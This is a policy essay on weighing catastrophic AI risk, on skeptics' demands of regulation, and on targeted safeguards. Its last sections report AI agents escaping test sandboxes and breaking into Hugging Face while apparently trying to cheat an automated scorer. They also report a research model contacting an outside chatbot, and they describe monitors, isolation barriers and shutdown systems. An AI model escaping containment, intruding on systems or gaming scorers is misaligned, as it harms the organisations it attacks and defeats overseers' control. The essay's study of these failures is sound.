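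Nobody has measured how well spending on measures to reduce AI risk works. Jones gives no data for his assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and his figures for effectiveness range from 0.01 in the rough estimate to 0.275 in the baseline. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, also consider the effectiveness of such measures uncertain. They suggest disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers as near-term improvements, and both could produce some of the missing evidence.

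A small budget for an unusually effective safeguard may be worthwhile even if a large general budget isn't. The $10 billion measure has to lower the risk by at least 3 in a million to justify its cost. If it were only as effective per dollar as the average spending in Jones's baseline, it would lower the risk by a little under 1 in a million, which isn't enough. A safeguard four times as effective as that average would justify the cost.

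### The price of slower progress

Jones also leaves out the cost of delaying AI, which matters greatly to skeptics. He weighed faster growth against extinction in an earlier model, but in the 2025 paper he assumes that AI will be developed and works out how much to spend on making it safer. The only cost of safety in that paper is the consumption people give up to pay for it, and the spending doesn't slow AI progress or make patients wait longer for new medicines. His reasoning therefore applies most directly to measures such as publicly funded safety research, which he suggests governments might pay for by, for example, taxing the chips used for AI. A rule that delays new models has to pass a harder test, because the value of whatever arrives late belongs in the numerator of the break-even formula.

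*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quantifies part of the loss from this delay. It models a company that divides its computing power between improving its AI, researching safety and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late any new capability may arrive. The company can take computing power for extra safety research from customer services, which keeps progress on schedule, or from capabilities research, which delays every later capability. Delaying capabilities gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives, but the world also spends longer at each level of danger.

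In Gan's baseline, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Slowing capability research as well, under the best rule Gan tested, improves these results by less than one percentage point. If that were true of real companies, a regulator could get nearly all the protection without slowing progress. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the size of the reductions depends on how productive safety research is in the model. Gan's method is also closer to cost-effectiveness analysis than to cost-benefit analysis, because the regulator gets as much safety as possible from a fixed sacrifice, and the results don't show whether that sacrifice is worth making.

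### When the numbers become unreliable

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think that describing nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities misleads people, and that we can only tell stories about such events. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (2022), Alasdair Phillips-Robins disagrees, citing Milton Friedman's point that people's choices imply probabilities anyway. He recommends that American agencies use quantified cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophic risks.

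Phillips-Robins also cites the Dutch book argument, which shows that people whose bets break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents each for two tickets, one that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow and one that returns $1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 cents. The argument is a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but consistent probabilities may still be badly wrong. One person can consistently put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 50 percent.

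Even Phillips-Robins warns against relying on the numbers alone when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, a technology might have a 1-in-10 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, a 1-in-100 chance of $100 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion. The expected losses are $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The least likely disaster contributes the most, although analysts know the least about it. Leaving it out cuts the total from $11.1 billion to $1.1 billion, while adding a still rarer and larger disaster raises the total, so the result depends mainly on which disasters they include.

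If only living people count, the loss from extinction has an upper limit, since no disaster can kill more Americans than there are. But that limit, $3,400 trillion, is so high that very small probabilities can still decide whether a measure passes. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, so almost any cheap measure passes if its supporters may assume that it achieves that much. No experiment could confirm such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

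Opponents can use the same arithmetic against a safety rule. If they assume that the rule will drive some research to less careful developers and so raise the risk of extinction by two in a million, it has an expected loss of $6.8 billion, twice the gain its supporters calculated. Without evidence about which effect is larger, the result only reflects the guess that went into it. For a measure to pass meaningfully, its supporters need evidence that it lowers the risk on balance, such as a test in which it stops a model from helping with a dangerous task.

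Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies publish a detailed argument in words alongside the numbers whenever the result depends on very small probabilities of very large gains or losses. Phillips-Robins also warns against demanding implausibly definite proof from people who want to reduce such risks, because all their estimates will be uncertain.

### Ranking measures without probabilities

Some measures can be compared without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. If one measure costs less than another and protects at least as well in every plausible scenario, it is the better choice. Under the break-even formula, a $1 trillion measure has to lower the risk 100 times as much as a $10 billion one has to in order to justify its cost. Officials may be able to judge whether the larger measure would lower the risk 100 times as much as the smaller one, even if they have no idea how large the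 risk is.

They can also prefer measures that would be useful in many different futures. For terrorism, where planners don't know what kind of attack to expect, Jackson (2008) recommended in *Consequence Prevention* combining measures that prevent attacks with others that limit the damage, and choosing those that perform well across a range of threats. For AI, better protective equipment against disease is a good candidate. Shulman and Thornley list it among the ways to reduce biological risks, and it would help whether a virus came from a terrorist with an AI model, a laboratory accident or nature. The later RAND paper recommends that power and communications companies keep the ability to run their systems without AI, which would help after an ordinary software failure as well as an attack by a hostile AI.

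A measure ranks lower if it makes sense in only one possible future, especially if it does harm in the others. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises this objection to drastic interventions that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control. It argues that if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, the main dangers will be familiar ones such as inequality, and such interventions will make matters much worse. It recommends resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks and reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy. Better information would also help with the cost-benefit calculation, because it could replace some of the guesses about how well each safeguard works.

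## What more do skeptics of precaution demand before a measure is allowed?

Many skeptics of precautionary regulation accept the catastrophe exception in some form. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technologies without asking a regulator first. But he thinks some precautionary regulation may be necessary against autonomous weapons, since everyone would agree that the risks are tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 guide to judging AI regulation, James Broughel similarly would find legal restrictions on access to AI software reasonable if it were likely to give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Broughel wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, two American think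 tanks that favour free markets.

Both men attach further conditions to any remedy. Some conditions narrow the exception by steering regulators towards certain measures and away from others, and someone who has granted the exception can still insist on these. Other conditions cancel it, because no measure could satisfy them until the catastrophe had happened or somebody had worked out its probability. Anyone who insists on one of these is no longer granting the exception.

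### Showing that there is a problem

Broughel starts from how American agencies are supposed to justify regulations. They show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the possible solutions and rank them. To show that a problem exists, they have to identify a market failure, where people's needs go unmet although someone could meet them at an acceptable price. This usually happens because people lack information or find it hard to act together. Agencies then need evidence that the failure is severe or systemic, and they have to find its cause. If a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of one race, auditors could correct each mistake by hand, but Broughel compares this to mopping the floor under a leaky roof. The cause may be that the developers trained the system on too few faces of that race.

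In theory, it is easy to find a market failure behind an AI catastrophe. A company that releases a model early keeps the profit, but if the model helps someone start a pandemic, nearly all of the loss falls on other people. Evidence is harder to get because regulators can't observe the pandemic in advance, but they can test whether a model gives untrained people useful help with a pathogen. Such a test would show that the capability exists, though not that anyone will use it. If that counts as proof of a problem, the demand allows safeguards against demonstrated dangers but not restrictions based on vaguely described ones.

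In one passage, Broughel would reserve the most stringent oversight for harms that are "fairly likely" as well as devastating and irreversible. But the exception covers catastrophes whose likelihood nobody knows, so nobody could use it if they first had to show that the catastrophe was fairly likely. Sunstein also asks for evidence of a "not-so-low" probability, but only before a society accepts ruinous costs. In another passage, Broughel asks advocates to show that the harm is relatively likely "under certain conditions". That requirement is easier to meet, because scientists could show that a pathogen would probably kill millions if someone released it, without knowing whether anyone will.

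He also suggests waiting for AI risks to emerge before dealing with them. He admits this may not work for existential risks, but presumes there will be early signs of trouble. Those signs help only if someone is looking for them and can act in time, so even a policy of waiting gives governments a reason to test models and make developers report incidents. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

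### Putting numbers on the danger

Broughel warns against Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little Pascal believes him, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Broughel thinks some advocates of AI regulation argue the same way, by treating any cost as justified if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction.

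Although Broughel defends cost-benefit analysis, he would put less weight on it when the loss is close to infinite, because the calculation can then mislead. He would instead ask for evidence that the problem is real and that the proposed measure works. Where the main goal is to avoid a disaster, he thinks cost-effectiveness analysis can make sense. On that point he asks for less than Sunstein, who always wants to know what a society would lose. But he also asks whether regulators can achieve the desired outcome at a reasonable cost and, like Sunstein, wants them to compare the risks that a rule reduces with the risks it increases.

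The warning about Pascal's mugging rules out measures supported only by a minuscule probability of an enormous loss, but not measures that address a risk of 1 or 5 percent. A skeptic can reply that these higher figures are guesses as well. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued similarly on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that AI-caused extinction is so unlike any earlier event that history offers no guide to its probability. They also held that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a reliable probability for every restriction would prevent governments from ever using the catastrophe exception to justify one.

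Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied to them. This is the Lawfare article that applies maximin to AI. He points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He also disputes that history is useless. To estimate the risk of extinction, he would divide the scenario into parts and look for precedents for each:

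- For the arrival of AI that surpasses people in general, a forecaster can look at the narrow fields, such as chess and Go, where it already does.
- For the failure to align it with human goals, there are systems that have gone wrong in testing. One learned to sort data quickly by deleting all of it.
- For the extinction of a less capable species, there are the animals that humans and invasive species have wiped out. Other species now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

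Multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall risk, provided each is conditional on the earlier steps happening. Looking at the same precedents, one person might choose 80, 50 and 50 percent and get 20 percent, while another might choose 20, 10 and 5 percent and get 0.1 percent, which is 200 times lower. Tokson's method therefore produces a range rather than the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing, but a range is often enough for break-even analysis. Even if the risk of a catastrophe that killed every American were only 0.1 percent, a $10 billion measure would justify its cost by removing 0.3 percent of that risk.

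Tokson also relies on expert opinion, but slightly overstates it. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, but in the survey that Jones cites, this was true only under some wordings of the question.

He accepts that a regulation may be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of the innovation it impedes outweigh the uncertain harms. This concession helps skeptics, but it also means that if regulators must quantify the harm a rule prevents, skeptics should have to quantify the progress it prevents. Broughel criticises advocates of regulation for offering almost no empirical evidence. Yet he says that hasty rules will probably cause the United States to fall behind in AI, perhaps letting China overtake it, without estimating how much any particular rule would slow American companies.

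### Counting lost innovation

Skeptics have figures for some of the harm caution does. *Counterpoint*, an article by Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, collects several. American regulators caused up to 15,000 deaths by taking too long to approve the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and driverless cars might prevent up to 90 percent of such deaths. In a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, a regulatory delay of 5 percent leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25 percent to 112,400. Broughel adds the example of golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years.

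Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin extended the argument to the whole economy in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. They warned that precaution would slow AI's development and limit its use, which would hold back economic growth and social progress. They proposed instead an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technologies because most are beneficial and pose little risk. That presumption is sensible for most software, but it doesn't settle how governments should treat the few systems that might cause a catastrophe.

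Lost innovation is a real harm, and the break-even formula can include it. Suppose a rule for frontier AI delayed so many useful products that 15,500 Americans died. To offset those deaths, the rule would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans by about 46 in a million, for example from 1 percent to 0.9954 percent. If the delay caused 112,400 deaths, the required reduction would be about 330 in a million. Accepting this demand rules out measures that slow AI in general and offer little protection, but a safeguard against AI helping with pathogens could pass easily, since it wouldn't delay driverless cars.

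The estimates of lost lives are uncertain too. The 90 percent in *Counterpoint* is an upper limit, and the number of deaths a delay causes depends on how safe the cars turn out to be and how quickly people adopt them. If regulators have to discard predictions about AI disasters because they rest on assumptions, they should treat predictions about AI's benefits the same way.

### Preferring the least restrictive measure

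Broughel complains that regulators often analyse only the option they have already chosen. He lists nine options for driverless car safety, including no action, self-regulation, voluntary testing guidelines, mandatory testing, minimum performance standards, liability rules and a public database of accidents. He wants regulators to start with the status quo, the repeal of existing rules, private standards and current law. If they need new rules, he favours flexible ones, such as disclosure requirements or rules that specify a result instead of a design. For example, regulators could require a car to recognise pedestrians with a certain accuracy and let the manufacturer choose the sensors.

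This demand narrows the exception without cancelling it, as long as regulators compare measures that protect equally well. It rules out licensing if testing and disclosure would provide as much protection. Broughel is especially suspicious of licences because they keep out small companies and open-source developers, and because the largest companies may shape the rules in their favour. He would want a licensing scheme to have a clear path to success, flexibility for small competitors and an easy way to repeal it, such as a rule that it lapses after a set time unless there is strong evidence that it works. A narrow scheme with an expiry date might meet those conditions, although he doubts that anyone has proposed one.

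Thierer's order of preference is more fixed. He would build on existing laws and on "soft law", meaning informal rules, norms and voluntary agreements. Several US agencies already cover particular uses of AI. *Counterpoint* cites the Food and Drug Administration for health, the Securities and Exchange Commission for automated trading and the highway safety agency for driverless cars. Courts can also apply the law on defective products.

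Existing law is a good starting point where it covers the danger, but it often doesn't. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that governments accumulate "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare this to programmers taking shortcuts to meet a deadline, which makes each new feature harder to build than the last. Agencies can also be slow to use the powers they have. A 2019 executive order directed them to prepare plans for regulating AI, but by December 2022 only 5 of the 41 major agencies had done so, according to Michael Frank's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

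Soft law is easy to adopt and change, but companies can ignore it. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist American think tank Third Way, notes that developers who voluntarily submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can withdraw at any time. Third Way wants mandatory testing and would bar models that fail from public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts soft law as a temporary solution but warns against a decade of voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce. These objections still leave room to prefer soft law where it protects as well as a statute would. But if regulators had to wait for voluntary measures to fail before imposing binding rules, and the first failure could be a catastrophe, that preference would defeat the purpose of the catastrophe exception.

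AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects more to a rule's generality than to its strictness. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI applications by risk and imposes testing and monitoring on the high-risk ones. AEI argues that regulators developed such frameworks for older "big data" systems, and that the frameworks don't suit generative models such as ChatGPT, which come from a different computing paradigm. It recommends rules for specific applications instead of overarching regulation.

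If regulators accepted this argument in full, they could still regulate a diagnostic tool or a trading program, but they couldn't impose duties on a developer merely because of a model's size or general ability. Yet a catastrophe may not come from an approved application. Someone might use a general chatbot to plan an attack, or a company's model might escape control before release. Rules for hospitals and banks wouldn't cover either event. The argument is stronger if a dangerous capability counts as a specific case, because a rule against helping with pathogens can then apply to any model that can give such help.

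Writing for CSIS, Frank reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar worry about overregulation. In his view, the EU's broad classification limits the benefits of AI while doing little about catastrophes. He therefore recommends starting with existential risk, because governments that first address the most serious harms and obvious gaps in the law are less likely to regulate everything else. He compares this to NASA spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. His suggested measures include technical safeguards, safety certificates for people who work on the most advanced AI, and a chief safety officer at companies above a certain size or level of risk.

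### Acting only after harm

Under permissionless innovation, governments normally let a technology develop and step in once it has hurt someone. *Counterpoint* describes this approach as "post hoc or restitutionary" and reliant on courts, consumer protection agencies and insurance markets. One advantage is that governments spend nothing on harms that never happen. Thierer adds that people learn by trial and error, and that excessive regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

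But compensation requires surviving victims or heirs. Extinction would leave none, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that humanity can't approach existential risks by trial and error. Thierer quotes him and answers that this doesn't make precaution the right default, since stopping technological development would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere. That is a good argument against a general ban on invention, but not against testing models for one dangerous capability.

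A universal rule of acting only after harm would cancel the catastrophe exception. It would exclude mandatory tests before release, thresholds, and pauses. The rule is compatible with the exception if it applies only to harms that money can repair. *Counterpoint* allows "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems" and mentions existential threats as possible candidates for control.

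R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's condition slightly differently: experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. The word "concrete" favours targeted safeguards over general restrictions. "Near-term" is more troublesome because some protections take years to build, and a government that can start only when the threat is close may have too little time to finish them.

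### Avoiding a global regulator

Thierer asks whether international control could work and whether it might create even bigger existential risks. He considers a global regulatory authority unwise and unlikely to succeed. Most countries won't give up AI capabilities that their adversaries are developing. Code is also harder to track than uranium, and an authority that tried to track it might need mass surveillance. Treaties coincided with a fall in the number of nuclear weapons, from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000 by the time he wrote. But he points out that nobody can tell how much of the success was due to international efforts and how much to the weapons' great expense.

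Accepting this argument would rule out a world AI agency. It would still allow national safeguards and the international cooperation that Thierer recommends, such as constant communication between governments, shared norms among developers and agreements between small groups of countries. The demand narrows the exception because it is a stricter form of the test that a precaution must not create its own catastrophic risk. But opponents of a treaty also need evidence. Although some countries would probably cheat or refuse to sign, the treaty might still reduce the danger if the most capable developers complied.

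### Resilience and institutional reform

Broughel wants resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it, to be the default response to AI risk. He thinks prevention tends to make society poorer, while markets make it richer and better able to cope with all kinds of danger. He supports this with eight scenarios that vary in how severe the risk is and how feasible a solution is. Resilience is the better choice in four, and the other four could go either way.

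Counting scenarios is a weak argument, since the scenarios may not be equally likely. It becomes much weaker once someone grants that the risk is existential, because only three of the eight scenarios then remain. Resilience is better in the one where prevention is infeasible, almost by definition. Broughel leaves the choice open in the other two, where prevention is feasible at a high or a low cost. His framework therefore contains no presumption against feasible prevention under the exception.

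Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a better case for resilience. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend only on aligning those models with human goals or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad portfolio of defences with resilience, now the most neglected part, at its centre.

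Their other remedy is to reform institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials may become the obstacle, and they would ask how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient. They criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged and people who see slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, but they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their position therefore rules out relying on a single control or protecting the status quo for its own sake, but leaves room for targeted safeguards and possibly for a delay with a definite purpose.

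Resilience can stop a smaller disaster from growing into a catastrophe, but it can't replace prevention entirely, since nobody recovers from extinction. Skeptics who demand funding for resilience alongside prevention narrow the exception, but a demand to rely on resilience alone would give up any protection against the worst outcomes, unless prevention really were impossible.

### How the skeptics' remedies have changed

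Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their remedies. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, already compared AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet and recommended resilience. By November 2026 they and Bommasani were founding an organisation to study institutional reform and to measure whether AI can automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models to get early warning of AI's effects. Regular tests could show whether one of the conditions for very rapid progress is being met. They won't supply a probability of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody could estimate reliably.

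Thierer now calls for federal legislation, though mainly to prevent other regulation. He urged Congress to act promptly on a national AI policy in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). Earlier, in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he had complained that European rules and state mandates were putting pressure on American companies. By November 2026, he was warning in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a growing patchwork of state laws would burden smaller companies and threaten open-source AI. Londono likewise argues in the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrides state law.

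Thierer opposes sweeping controls as firmly as before. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal department for AI and impose prison sentences of up to 20 years. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman rejected it as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech.

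The American government has shown that informal regulation can be intrusive too. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that a June 2026 order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. By October the administration had an unpublished framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Thierer had warned in June, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that politically unpopular companies could become targets. Skeptics who prefer soft law because it restrains companies less therefore have to consider that it may also restrain officials less. A public statute that covered a few dangerous capabilities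 and expired unless Congress renewed it would be easier to challenge and would meet more of the skeptics' demands.

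## Which safeguards reduce the danger without restricting AI in general?

Skeptics of precaution find targeted safeguards the easiest measures to accept. Seven kinds matter most for catastrophic risks. Several concern a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | A developer releases a model without knowing what it can do | Expert staff, computing power, time before release |
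| Filtering training data | A model learns skills that mainly help attackers | Less help for legitimate work in the same field |
| Refusing or rerouting requests | A user asks for help with an attack | Some legitimate users get a refusal or a worse answer |
| Securing model weights | A thief runs the model without its safeguards | Security spending, less convenient research |
| Isolating training and tests | A model interferes with outside systems during development | Slower research |
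| Halting running systems | A model misbehaves and nobody stops it in time | Constant monitoring, false alarms |
| Emergency plans | Nobody knows who should act, or when | Staff time and exercises |

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers test first because the results determine which other safeguards a model needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive a Critical rating, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected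 systems without a person guiding each step.

Governments can also run such tests. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, as Forkast reported. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also found that its safeguards didn't block hacking requests, which it helped with "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot published the weights anyway, so the test informed governments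 about the danger without reducing it.

Government testing costs very little. CAISI has had about $10 million a year. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes raising this to $59.2 million, including $34.2 million for 100 staff and $5 million for computing power. If each life is valued at $10 million, the larger budget breaks even by preventing six expected deaths a year. Cutting the annual probability of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 2 in 100 million would be enough. But testing prevents deaths only if someone acts on the results.

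Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model for long tasks saw kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that developers can learn from failures they have already seen, but weaker evidence that they can catch new kinds of failure.

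### Filtering data and refusing requests

Filtering is meant to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement and left the new model still far better at hacking.

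One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Filtering may work better where an attack depends on specialised facts that few other tasks require. The model seems to have lost little general ability, since Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, still places it near the frontier, although he notes that the figures came from Moonshot's launch announcement. The measure also makes the model less useful to security teams that need a working attack to prove a flaw.

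Even a modest reduction in dangerous knowledge matters more for an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Users can quickly remove its refusals, but they would have to train it further to add knowledge it never learned.

Refusals suit models that stay on the developer's own computers. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes these methods as early-stage and documents their known limits. Developers can also reroute requests instead of refusing them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This way, a legitimate user still gets an answer, but an attacker gets less help than the strongest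 model could give.

The harm to legitimate users depends on how often the classifier flags them by mistake and what happens when it does. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and the classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000. It will then flag about 100 legitimate requests for every attack. The harm is small if those users get a slightly worse answer about computer security, but it could be substantial if they are vaccine researchers who can't use the model at all. A regulator would want to know the error rate before requiring the classifier.

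Developers can reduce that drawback by checking who the user is. OpenAI offers fuller capabilities to vetted security experts through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind model. It also investigates suspicious use afterwards, which lets it combine evidence from several accounts. An attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions may get past a classifier that checks one question at a time, but an investigation may still detect the attacker.

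Securing a model's weights protects the other safeguards, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found security measures in eleven companies' policies and capability thresholds in nine. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends protecting training environments during development, then safeguarding the weights and restricting access once the model is in use. Security can't help when a developer publishes the weights.

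### What the safeguards missed in July 2026

The most informative test of voluntary safeguards was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

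METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told them to do so. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The attack did not improve their scores.

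In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes four weaknesses in its safeguards:

- It had not applied the protections that its customers' models have. In a later test, adding the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.
- It already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs, but did not run them on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
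- It had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.
- One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed after repairs.

The first two weaknesses matter most for policy because OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, but did not use them where the danger was greatest. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that switching off a safeguard "is a human decision" (quoted in Governance Intelligence). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. A test for dangerous capabilities can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, so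 it needs stronger isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI's figures probably overstate how well its monitors work, because the company improved them using what it learned from the investigation and then tested them on the same kinds of behaviour. METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company's planned remedies were outside their remit, so their report doesn't confirm how well the monitors would have worked.

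The incident also complicates the usual argument for layered safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the "Swiss cheese" diagram in the International AI Safety Report, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. If three layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 0.1 percent get through. But in July the layers did not fail independently. OpenAI ran the tests without its product safeguards or monitors, so most of the protection depended on isolation, and little was left to stop the agents when that failed.

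### Isolation and the ability to halt

OpenAI has since rebuilt the isolation around its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarised in detail, describes the new arrangements. OpenAI now trains frontier models inside three barriers. One limits what a model may do, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the last leaves the whole group of computers without a live internet connection. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it doesn't yet trust training to make a model behave safely. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

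OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the barriers. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these test agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. Finding such flaws in a deliberate test is much better than finding them in another break-in. The results suggest that isolation needs continual inspection and repair as models improve.

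Other organisations have had similar incidents. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake let Kimi K3 out of an isolated test environment in Britain, though it did no direct harm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

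When isolation fails, somebody has to notice and stop the model. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused some of its training to fix the problem.

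OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research models. *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. It works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't rely on researchers to write a stop function into each program. If staff had been able to use it on September 20 as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the model would have stopped in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

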